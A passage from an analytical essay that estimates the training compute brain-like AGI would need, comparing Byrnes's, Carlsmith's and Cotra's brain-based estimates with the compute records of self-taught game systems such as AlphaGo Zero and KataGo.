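Other methods don't narrow the range. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second. Comparing communication inside the brain with communication inside computers gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits the brain to about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second, but this limit is too high to be useful.

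### How Byrnes gets to 10¹⁴

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the same multiplication and revises almost every part of it downwards:

| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes | Byrnes's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | The higher count relies on an unexplained figure and on rounding up |
| Signals per second | 0.1 to 1 | Nearer 0.1 | The fast-firing neurons are small, so few synapses belong to them |
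| FLOP per signal | 1 to 100 | 1 | The receiving branches may do only simple logic |
| Writing the algorithm directly for a chip | No reduction | Perhaps 100 times less | The pocket calculator |
| Leaving out smell and similar functions | No reduction | Perhaps 2 times less | An AI doesn't need them |

Evidence supports the first two revisions. Cortical pyramidal cells have thousands of synapses each, but many other neurons have far fewer, and Byrnes says the higher count does not account for this. Lennie's energy calculation supports a low firing rate. Together, the two revisions give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second.

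The third depends partly on an uncertain assumption about how neurons work. Byrnes cites a model in which a branch of a neuron responds only if a cluster of neighbouring synapses all receive signals at once. A chip could check that with far less than one FLOP per signal. A computer engineer objected in the comments that every synapse has a strength, so a computer must multiply and add at each one 1,000 times a second, which he calculated as 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Byrnes agreed that his model leaves things out, but said neuroscientists still disagree about whether some synapses have finely graded strengths at all. He also cites the researcher davidad's estimate of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would come to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

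Byrnes thinks that someone who understood the brain's algorithm could write a program for it that needs much less computation than a synapse-by-synapse count of operations implies. He compares such a count to simulating a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or it can get the same answer with orders of magnitude more work by simulating every transistor in a calculator as it multiplies them. He suggests a 100-fold reduction but says he is stating the number without justification.

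Examples from computing suggest that such savings can be large. Carlsmith imagines someone applying his method to a V100, an Nvidia chip, without knowing how it works. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's real speed. In December 2025, Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to run a perfectly faithful emulation on a 3-gigahertz PC, whereas emulations good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The two PCs' clock speeds differ by a factor of 120, close to the saving Byrnes assumes.

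These examples may not carry over, because one FLOP per signal is already a drastic simplification that ignores the currents, the chemistry and the shape of the neuron. The estimate therefore already includes some of the saving. A synapse might correspond to one multiplication in the algorithm rather than to one transistor, in which case there would be nothing left to save. Some evidence does support Byrnes, since about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, but nobody knows how much of the network's work they capture.

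But Byrnes can reach 10¹⁴ without the calculator, by taking the top of his range for signals and counting one FLOP for each. With the hundredfold saving, his assumptions would give 10¹¹ to 10¹², which is why he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound.

That description seems too strong, because he doesn't separately count the computation needed to work out when neurons fire. In the Izhikevich model, which Carlsmith considers a decent default, this alone comes to 10¹⁵. A program might avoid most of this computation by calculating each neuron's output in batches, or the calculator saving might offset it. So 10¹⁴ is a reasonable estimate towards the lower end of a wide range, but it is an upper bound only if one accepts Byrnes's view of what neurons do.

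### A lifetime of operations

The lifetime anchor is an estimate of training compute equal to the computation a brain performs while growing up. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds and thirty years is 9.5 × 10⁸, so the brain speeds above give:

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | 20 years (FLOP) | 30 years (FLOP) | Cost of 30 years at the reference price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low figure) | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | $22,000 |
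| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 6.3 × 10²² | 9.5 × 10²² | $220,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 6.3 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²³ | $2.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high figure) | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | $220 million |

The choice between twenty and thirty years matters little compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed, which makes the largest entry in each column 10,000 times the smallest. Greenblatt's example is based on 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which over twenty years corresponds to a brain speed of about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, between Byrnes's estimate and Carlsmith's.

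Every figure in the table is below the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4. With a learning method as efficient as the brain's, the largest developers could do the training run if the brain's speed is anywhere in Carlsmith's range. If it is instead 10²¹ FLOP per second, the estimate from the seven-layer network, thirty years would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is more than any developer could supply.

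One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that the brain's language areas perform at most about 10²² operations while a person grows up. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By that estimate, the brain learns language with at least 30 times less computation than GPT-3 did, and from far less text. The comparison is rough, partly because GPT-3 learned more facts than any person, while people can do much more with language.

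### Cotra's two anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the brain to forecast when someone could train transformative AI, which she defines as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Her threshold differs from Byrnes's, but a system that could do all human intellectual work would probably meet it. Her report combines six ways of estimating the training compute. As Epoch AI explain, one counts the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up, and another, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

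The lifetime anchor starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This figure is based on the assumption that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, most of it in very small animals, over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared.

Cotra raises the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to a median of about 10²⁸, and gives it only 5% of the weight in her forecast, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. (CeSIA gives the unadjusted figure as 10²⁷, which is inconsistent with a brain speed of 10¹⁵.) She raises it because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She similarly assumes elsewhere in the report that a transformative system would need ten times the brain's speed to run, because the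 designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. She also objected that if the unadjusted anchor were right, the training would have been affordable for years, yet no one had built such a system.

The increase of four orders of magnitude is thus a judgement about engineers, and better measurements of the brain wouldn't test it. It serves the same purpose as Greenblatt's handicap of 1,000 but is ten times as large. The adjusted figure of 10²⁸ is 2 to 10 times the probable size of the largest training run of late 2026, so the biggest developers should reach it soon if their runs keep growing.

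At the reference price, the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about 2 × 10²³ dollars, far more than anyone could spend. The anchor is more useful as an upper bound, since evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and a search that was should waste less computation. Even that bound may be too low, because it includes the computation in the animals but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms and tries an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

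The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the AI boom but judges that its headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The forecast put most of its weight on anchors far above the lifetime anchor. Its failure would be only weak evidence that those anchors were too high, because the forecast dates also depend on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve.

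### What a genome can hand down

A baby's brain is already tuned at birth, unlike an untrained network with arbitrary settings. Cotra thinks that, over hundreds of millions of generations, evolution tuned the brain's layout, its motivation and attention, the course of childhood, and the rules by which synapses change. If so, counting only one lifetime leaves out most of the computation.

Evolution can pass on only as much information as the genome holds, which is 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome has at most one bit for every 17,000 of them, too little to specify the strength of each. Stored as 16-bit parameters, the whole genome would make a network of 375 million parameters, a quarter of the size of GPT-2. Much less is available for the brain's learning rules, because the genome also encodes the rest of the body. Adults must therefore acquire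 detailed knowledge, such as a language or the streets of a city, during their own lives.

But a small file can take a lot of computation to find. Carlsmith mentions an 800-bit number (approximately) whose prime factors took some 900 years of processor time to find, though they fit in a few lines. The genome's size is therefore a measure of how much information a developer would have to copy from evolution, but it is almost no help in estimating how long rediscovering that information would take.

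Cotra estimates what the search could cost if a developer did it by meta-learning, in which an ordinary training algorithm searches for a system that is itself a good learner. One trial then has to last long enough to show how well the system learns. Her formula is:

training compute = FLOP/s of the system × seconds per trial × number of trials

The number of trials is about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. She applies this to a system that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes 3 billion parameters, a speed of 10¹¹ FLOP/s and trials of one hour, which puts the system somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it takes 6.5 × 10¹⁰ trials and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as all of GPT-4's training.

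The same formula gives about 7 × 10³³ FLOP for a search over 750 million parameters (the genome's size in bytes) if the system runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and each trial lasts a year. Cotra regards trials as long as an animal generation as a naive starting point, since shorter ones might be enough. For example, human judges could tell a system within minutes whether it was on a promising path, and skills learned on short problems might extend to long ones.

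Byrnes expects the search to be far easier. He thinks the genome's contribution to intelligence consists largely of settings and a wiring plan, which a small team could work out by trial and error. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to design such a learning rule by hand, because the standard training algorithm had been in use for decades without a dramatic gain in sample efficiency. The tenfold savings in data since then still leave training far less efficient than a child's learning. Her point is good evidence that the rule is hard to find, but weaker evidence that finding it takes computation rather than a new idea.

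Whether the search for the rule counts as training compute depends on how it is done. If people find the rule through small experiments and neuroscience papers, the search counts as research, and the training run that follows takes about one lifetime of compute. If a developer finds it by meta-learning, the search counts as training compute for the first system, because those operations produced it. Either way, a second developer who obtains the rule doesn't have to repeat the search. The evolution objection can therefore mean that the first system needs an enormous amount of compute, as Greenblatt expects for other reasons, while a copy still needs only about as much as the lifetime anchor estimates.

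### Memory and the movement of data

A computer also needs enough memory to store what the system has learned, and connections fast enough to get that information to the processor in time. Carlsmith assumes both, so we can't tell from his figures which machine would be good enough.

Byrnes got his original figure of 10 gigabytes by comparing people with GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it held 100 times as much general knowledge and vocabulary as any person, which implies one gigabyte for a person. He thought such knowledge took up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives the same total. In June 2024 he corrected the figure to at most 100 gigabytes to allow for people with extraordinary memories.

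Even 100 gigabytes is very little for 10¹⁴ synapses. One study that Carlsmith cites estimates that a synapse can store 4.7 bits or more, which would give the brain at least 59 terabytes. Byrnes explains the difference by noting that synapses compute as well as store information. A fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex also has to learn separately to detect edges, while a program can use one edge detector everywhere.

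A commenter fairly objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, because the comparison works only if GPT-3 already stored everything that human language ability requires. Byrnes answers that people outdo language models mainly at working out things they don't yet know how to do. He attributes this advantage to a different way of learning rather than to more stored information.

In a second correction of June 2024, Byrnes acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain ends up with and the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all wrong, until experience favours a few. This would explain why developers get better results from training a large model and then compressing it than from training a small one. Byrnes left his probabilities unchanged, partly because he guesses that fewer than 1% of the brain's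 signals are involved in tracking these explanations. But a system in training must store all the explanations, however rarely it updates them, so 100 gigabytes could be far too low for the training run even if it is right for the finished system.

| Basis of the estimate | Memory | RTX 4090s needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes, corrected in 2024 | 100 gigabytes | 5 | 2 |
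| One byte for each of 6.8 × 10¹³ connections | 68 terabytes | 2,800 | 850 |

The last row comes from the computer engineer in the comments, who allowed 48 data-centre cards for the arithmetic and concluded that memory would take about 20 times as many. Jacob Cannell's figure of about 1,000 graphics cards for training is similar. At 24 gigabytes each, those cards hold 24 terabytes, or about two bits per synapse. The two estimates don't support each other much, because both are based on the assumption that an AI needs about as much memory as the brain has synapses.

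As Byrnes understands it, Cannell argues that a more compact memory takes more computation to use, so Byrnes can't assume both a small memory and few operations. Byrnes responds by again comparing GPT-3 with the brain. He estimates that the brain's language areas perform 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought, and that GPT-3 needs only a tenth as many for a comparable step. GPT-3, the more compact system, therefore seems to use less computation. But this comparison assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a commenter who preferred 10¹³ found GPT-3 and the brain about equal. The brain's speed is too uncertain for the comparison to settle the question.

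In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also quotes Cannell on data movement in chips and brains. The graphics chips of 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes from memory, so they reach their top speed by using each number they fetch many times. The brain stores and processes data in the same place, so it doesn't have to move data between a memory and a processor.

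One commenter estimated that a copy of the brain's circuits would have to read about a byte for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is as much as 100 gaming cards can read. Storing the connections as full tables of numbers, the format these chips handle best, would avoid this problem but raise the arithmetic to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because most entries would be zeros and the chips would have to multiply by them all.

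Byrnes replies that nobody needs to copy the brain's circuits. An RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, which he thinks is probably plenty for thinking at human speed. People also don't seem to search their whole memory for each thought, since they sometimes need a hint to recall something they know.

This works better for running a system than for training one. Ten H100s can together read about 3.4 × 10¹³ bytes a second, enough to go through 100 gigabytes about 340 times. But at the 520-fold speed-up that a two-week training run needs, the system could read its whole memory only once per 1.5 seconds of its own experience. That may still be enough if most of the memory is idle, as Byrnes believes. If training takes tens of terabytes, ten H100s can't hold the system, and the number of chips depends on memory, however little arithmetic the method needs.

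### What would narrow the range

The researchers who built the seven-layer network proposed an experiment that could show whether the low estimates of brain speed are serious underestimates: teaching a living cortical neuron a task thought to need a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one neuron could do it, one FLOP per signal would be far too low. A failure would be weaker evidence, since the teaching method might be at fault. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could pass.

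An experiment on groups of neurons could support Byrnes's hundredfold saving. Researchers would build a ten-variable model of a local circuit, feed its output to the rest of an animal's brain in place of the circuit's own signals, and test whether the animal could still do a task that depends on the circuit. If it could, a program would not need to simulate every synapse.

A complete simulation of even a tiny nervous system would also help. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on one, told Carlsmith that researchers could start from a successful simulation and remove details in a principled way. The simplest version that still behaved like a worm would give the first tested figure for how much computation it takes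 to do the work of a whole nervous system.

Byrnes asks whether someone who can memorise thousands of books could also memorise books of random letters, which psychologists could test. Random letters don't compress, so the result would put a firmer lower limit on what a brain can store. Measuring the capacity needed for training would take a different experiment. Developers could give networks of many sizes the same small amount of experience, compress each one afterwards, and compare the smallest network that could learn a skill with the smallest compressed network that can still perform it.

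## What self-taught game and control systems have needed

Estimates based on the brain span four orders of magnitude, and nobody has built the system they describe. But researchers have built narrower systems that learned mainly from their own results, and we know roughly how much compute most of them took to train. The best known date from 2017 to 2019, when DeepMind and OpenAI devoted some of their largest training runs to games.

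In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without any human games to copy. He writes that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more work.

### How self-play works

AlphaZero, its predecessor AlphaGo Zero and the later open-source program KataGo all learn in nearly the same way, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes in detail. A neural network takes a position and predicts how promising each legal move is and who will win, though at first these predictions are random.

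Before each move, the program searches. Hundreds of times over, it follows a line of play from the current position and has the network evaluate where the line ends. At every branch, KataGo follows the move with the highest value of:

V + 1.1 × P × √(visits to all the moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

V is the average predicted result of the lines that have gone through the move so far, and P is the probability the network first gave the move. The second part shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search divides its time between moves that have gone well and moves it has barely examined.

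The search usually finds better moves than the network first predicted. After the game, training adjusts the move predictions towards the moves the search visited most, and the win prediction towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

Playing the games takes far more computation than learning from them. In its longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes an average of 211 moves a game. The search made 1,600 passes for each move, and evaluating a position took about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which gives:

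29 million × 211 × 1,600 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

For the learning itself, DeepMind used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as many operations as evaluating it:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which evidently leaves out the compute used to play the games. Epoch AI's older page *Tracking large scale AI models* put the program above 10²³ FLOP, which fits the total with the games included. The two figures differ by a factor of 500, so anyone who uses the smaller one will greatly underestimate how much compute self-play took. The larger figure is the training compute, because the program had only those games to learn from.

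### Practice inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules of the game to work out what follows from each move. A robot has no such rules, and neither does a program that sees only the pixels of a video game, so model-based methods learn to predict what follows from each action.

The agent first acts and records the images, its actions and its rewards. One network learns to compress each image into a list of numbers. Another learns to predict the next list and the reward from the current list and an action. The agent can then practise on these predictions. DreamerV3, a 2023 system, predicts 15 steps ahead from recorded moments and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to high predicted rewards. MuZero and its descendants, the EfficientZero systems, search through possible actions before each real one and learn from the search as AlphaZero does. The agent then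 returns to the real task and makes new recordings, which are used to correct the networks where their predictions were wrong.

Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a model of the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that model instead of in the real game. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes a long chain of gathering, toolmaking and digging, and it outperformed earlier imitation systems that had used 100 times more data. But it relied heavily on the human recordings, which covered parts of the game that a beginner acting at random would never reach.

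### The compute record

The table gives the main systems in order of date. The compute figures for OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, MuZero and DreamerV3 are Epoch AI's.

| System | Task | Human data used | Experience | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | None | 29 million games | 3.3 × 10²³ | Beat every earlier version of AlphaGo |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | None | 44 million games (chess) | About 4 × 10²² (Go) | Beat the leading programs in all three |
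| KataGo (2019) | Go | None | 4.2 million games | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, a war game | About 18 years of human games | 13,300 years of play | 1.1 × 10²³ | Reached the top human league |
| MuZero (2019) | Board games and Atari | None | 20 billion frames per Atari game | At least 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | Matched AlphaZero without having the rules |
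| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, a team battle game | None, but hand-designed rewards | About 45,000 years of play | 6.7 × 10²² | Beat the world champions |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Minecraft and over 150 other tasks | None | About two months of Minecraft | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | First to obtain diamonds without human examples |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Atari and simulated robots | None | Two hours per Atari game | No figure | Beat the human score in 15 of 26 games |
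| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Minecraft | 2,500 hours of recorded play | None in the real game | No figure | Obtained diamonds |

The figures for AlphaZero and KataGo are calculated from their hardware, assuming one-third utilisation. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 years on one TPU, Google's AI chip, and KataGo's at 1.4 years on one Nvidia V100. The MuZero figure is a minimum because it probably leaves out the compute used to play the games, as the AlphaGo Zero figure does. For AlphaStar, a separate calculation from the hardware gives 2 × 10²³, so even the better-documented entries could be off by a factor of two.

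If the brain runs at Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it uses 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in twenty years. OpenAI Five used slightly more than that to learn one video game, and AlphaGo Zero used five times as much to learn one board game. A professional player learns either game with a small part of that twenty-year total. By Byrnes's figure, the methods of 2017 to 2019 were therefore far less compute-efficient than a person. At Carlsmith's high figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the comparison reverses, because the brain would use about 200 times as much compute in twenty years as AlphaGo Zero did in training.

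The largest run in the table is also at least 3,000 times smaller than the probable largest run of late 2026. After 2019, the biggest budgets went to language models, so we have no public record of how these methods perform at today's scale without human data.

### Two hours of Atari

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested their system on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. The system's median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, and they called this superhuman performance. But three games (Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix) supply more than half of the total behind that mean, and in 11 of the 26 the system scored below the human. Some of the gaps are enormous:

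| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. An agent that starts with random moves may never get there, so it has no reward to learn from, and a model of the road doesn't help if it never predicts a point. A person sees at once that the goal is to cross. Machines can play the game, since two older and generally weaker systems scored about 25. Private Eye is harder because its rewards come after long searches for clues. None of the nine systems in the comparison reached 2% of the human score.

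Byrnes has a different objection to results like these. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games. If later work showed that it needed a real simulator for only 100 of them and could play the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how the system learns.

He is clearly right about training compute, since an imagined game takes operations too. The two hours of play measure how much real experience EfficientZero V2 needed, but show almost nothing about its compute. Imagined experience can take much less compute, however. On 20 simulated robot tasks, a rival system, TD-MPC2, predicted 9,216 imagined states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicted 32. Their average scores were nearly the same, 741 and 723. Wang and colleagues also found that their system's lead over others narrows when every system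 gets more real experience, which suggests that the method helps most when real experience is scarce.

### What KataGo saved

Go is the best case for measuring how much less compute a fixed skill needs once other people rework a method. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, a 50-fold reduction in compute. At the reference price, KataGo's run would cost about $4,000 today. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent part of 2026 rebuilding AlphaGo, gave Patel a similar figure of 40-fold.

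Wu removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in two-day runs and measured how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Saving |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only a quarter of moves, so that more games finish | 1.37-fold |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training data | 1.25-fold |
| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60-fold |
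| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30-fold |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65-fold |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55-fold |

Multiplied together, these give a 9.1-fold gain. Only the first four would transfer directly to other problems, and they account for a 3.6-fold gain. Wu thinks the tests understate the total because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the runs stopped. He attributes part of the remaining difference to better engineering.

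KataGo's prediction of who owns each point is especially relevant to Byrnes's view, because he expects a brain-like system to gain its advantage in a similar way, by learning from everything it observes and not only from rewards. The result of a lost game doesn't show which of some 200 moves was at fault, but the ownership map shows which part of the board the network misjudged. This richer signal helped KataGo, but by less than a factor of two.

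This reduction in compute happened within about two years of AlphaGo Zero, at roughly sevenfold a year, and one researcher with fewer than 30 chips achieved most of it. It's good evidence that the first system of a new kind can use far more compute than necessary and that later ones can need much less. But it's far smaller than the 15,000-fold reduction that would bring Greenblatt's example down to ten H100s. Training compute for Go programs also later rose again. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, about 30 times as long as the original, because the developers used the extra efficiency to make the program stronger.

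### From skilled to superhuman

Byrnes's analogy depends on what happens after a self-taught system reaches the level of a skilled person. In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt tried to measure how far such a system would still have to improve to become "strongly superhuman" at Go. He expresses skill in standard deviations, which measure distance from the average, and assumes between 100,000 and a million Go players. A skilled player is then about 2 standard deviations above the median, and the best player in the world is about 4.5 above it. Greenblatt takes "strongly superhuman" to mean 3 above the best player, or 7.5 above the median, which is 5.5 standard deviations beyond a skilled player.

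He gets the rate from the training curve of AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of a run, its rating rose from 2,400, around the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. That is about 1.9 standard deviations for 2.7 times more compute, which works out at a little over 4 for each factor of ten. Greenblatt thinks this flatters the method. Developers lower the learning rate late in a run, which produces a burst of improvement, and the network may have been the wrong size for the early stage. The larger network in the 40-day run seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings. He therefore uses 2 to 4 standard deviations per factor of ten:

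- At 4, the distance takes 10^(5.5/4), or 24 times more compute.
- At 2, it takes 10^(5.5/2), or 560 times more.

Greenblatt rounds this to between 30 and 300 times. For AI systems in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to bring an improvement of only 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

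The step is small in research effort but large in compute. AlphaGo Zero fully supports Byrnes on research effort, because DeepMind changed nothing between hour 15 and hour 40 and just let the program run. But if a brain-like system reached skilled-human level at Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, training it with 30 to 300 times as much compute would take 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost $1.4 million to $14 million at the reference price and keep ten H100s busy for 6 to 60 years. Thousands of companies could pay the lower price, but the project would need more than a few chips in an office.

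Byrnes replies that a system with human-level ability could also surpass any person if it were sped up, or if many copies of it ran and shared what they learned. Neither requires a longer training run, and Go doesn't test either one.

The field as a whole took many years to move through the human range, much longer than a single run, and people kept redesigning the programs during that time. Greenblatt also suspects, on circumstantial evidence, that the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, moved through the range substantially more slowly than AlphaGo Zero. If he is right, that would support his prediction that mixing in imitation would make a new paradigm's progress through the human range more gradual, but one game and one pair of programs are weak evidence for a general rule.

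A self-taught program that performs far above the human range can still have weaknesses that no strong human has. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent trained solely to exploit KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The opponent otherwise played poorly. Its strategy involves letting KataGo surround a group of stones while encircling KataGo's own. People could learn this strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

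### Small puzzle models and newer agents

In 2025, some very small models did surprisingly well at abstract puzzles. Each puzzle in the ARC collection shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It drafts an answer, then repeatedly passes the draft through the same network to correct it. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first ARC set and 8% in the harder second set, outscoring several language models with over 10,000 times as many parameters. Training took about three days on four H100s, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a cost of $800.

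This shows that reusing a small network many times can substitute for a much larger network, at least on one kind of problem. It's weak evidence about next-paradigm AI, because the model learned from puzzles that people had written and solved, with up to a thousand altered copies of each. It can only solve puzzles of this kind, and frontier language models have since scored much higher on both sets.

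Driving is a better test of learning without human examples. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving program for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator full of copies of itself, using no human driving data. It then outperformed the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, including ones built from recorded traffic, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. One machine with eight graphics chips simulated 42 years of driving per hour, so the run took a little over nine days. If the chips were A100s at the usual utilisation, the run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

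So a self-taught driver can need very little compute even though it needs thousands of years of practice. But its designers wrote the simulator and the rewards by hand, and the program receives the positions of the road and the other cars as numbers. A real car has to work out those positions from its cameras, and driving companies use much of their data for this.

Another line of work automates the search for the learning rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a large population of agents learn in many game environments while another network adjusted the rule they learned by. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules on the main Atari benchmark, and it improved when the search included more varied environments. Cotra had considered meta-learning a possible route to a better learning rule, but one that would take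 a great deal of compute. The result shows that meta-learning works for games, and that whoever has the compute for the widest search has an advantage in finding the rule, even if others can then use it with little compute.

### How far games can inform a forecast

Go suits a self-taught system unusually well. The rules fit on a page, so a perfect simulator takes almost no computation. Each game ends with a clear result, and an opponent of the right strength is always available. Drug development has none of these advantages. A trial takes years, nobody can simulate a patient accurately, and failure rarely reveals which decision caused it. The systems in the table learned from experience that was quick and easy to generate, so they are a poor guide to what learning needs in tasks where it isn't.

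People have argued about this since AlphaGo Zero appeared. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, stressed that a single network with no handcrafted features had become superhuman after three days. One reply at the time was that a narrow system built around a simple tool is little evidence about whether a broad system could be simple too. The record since then supports that reply. EfficientZero V2 falls short on exploration in games with distant rewards, and Dreamer lacks knowledge of the world when it has to practise without the real Minecraft. More self-play doesn't supply either.

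Self-taught learning may also need less compute than these game systems used. Most of them learn each game from scratch, so what they learn in one doesn't help with the next. A person who takes up Go already knows how to plan, count and learn from mistakes. A system that learned across many environments could learn such skills once and reuse them in each.

DeepMind tried this in 2021 with an agent that Epoch AI lists as GOAT. It trained on hundreds of thousands of generated games in a simulated 3D playground, and could then play unfamiliar games of the same kind, such as hide-and-seek, without further training. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly the amount Byrnes thinks would be enough for a human-level mind. With 2021 methods, that much compute produced a competent player of playground games. Byrnes says the right algorithm is missing, so the comparison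 doesn't refute him, but it shows how much better than the 2021 methods that algorithm would have to be.

A result that carried over to the open world would need to go beyond GOAT. A system would start from random settings, with no human text or recorded human play, and learn its own model of a varied world by exploring it. It would then have to do useful work somewhere nobody had written a simulator for, such as repairing unfamiliar machines in a real workshop, after about as much practice as a person needs. Its developers would have to report the total number of operations, including those used for practice inside its learned model. If the total came to around 10²³ FLOP, Byrnes's estimate would have its first direct support. If the system worked only at 10²⁶ FLOP, the next question would be whether somebody with 30 chips could cut the compute it needed, as Wu did for Go.

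## How many actors could train such a system

The number of actors who could train next-paradigm AI depends first on the size of the final training run. An actor here can be a person, a university group, a company or a government. The table shows the cost of runs of five sizes, assuming $2.74 per H100-hour and one-third utilisation.

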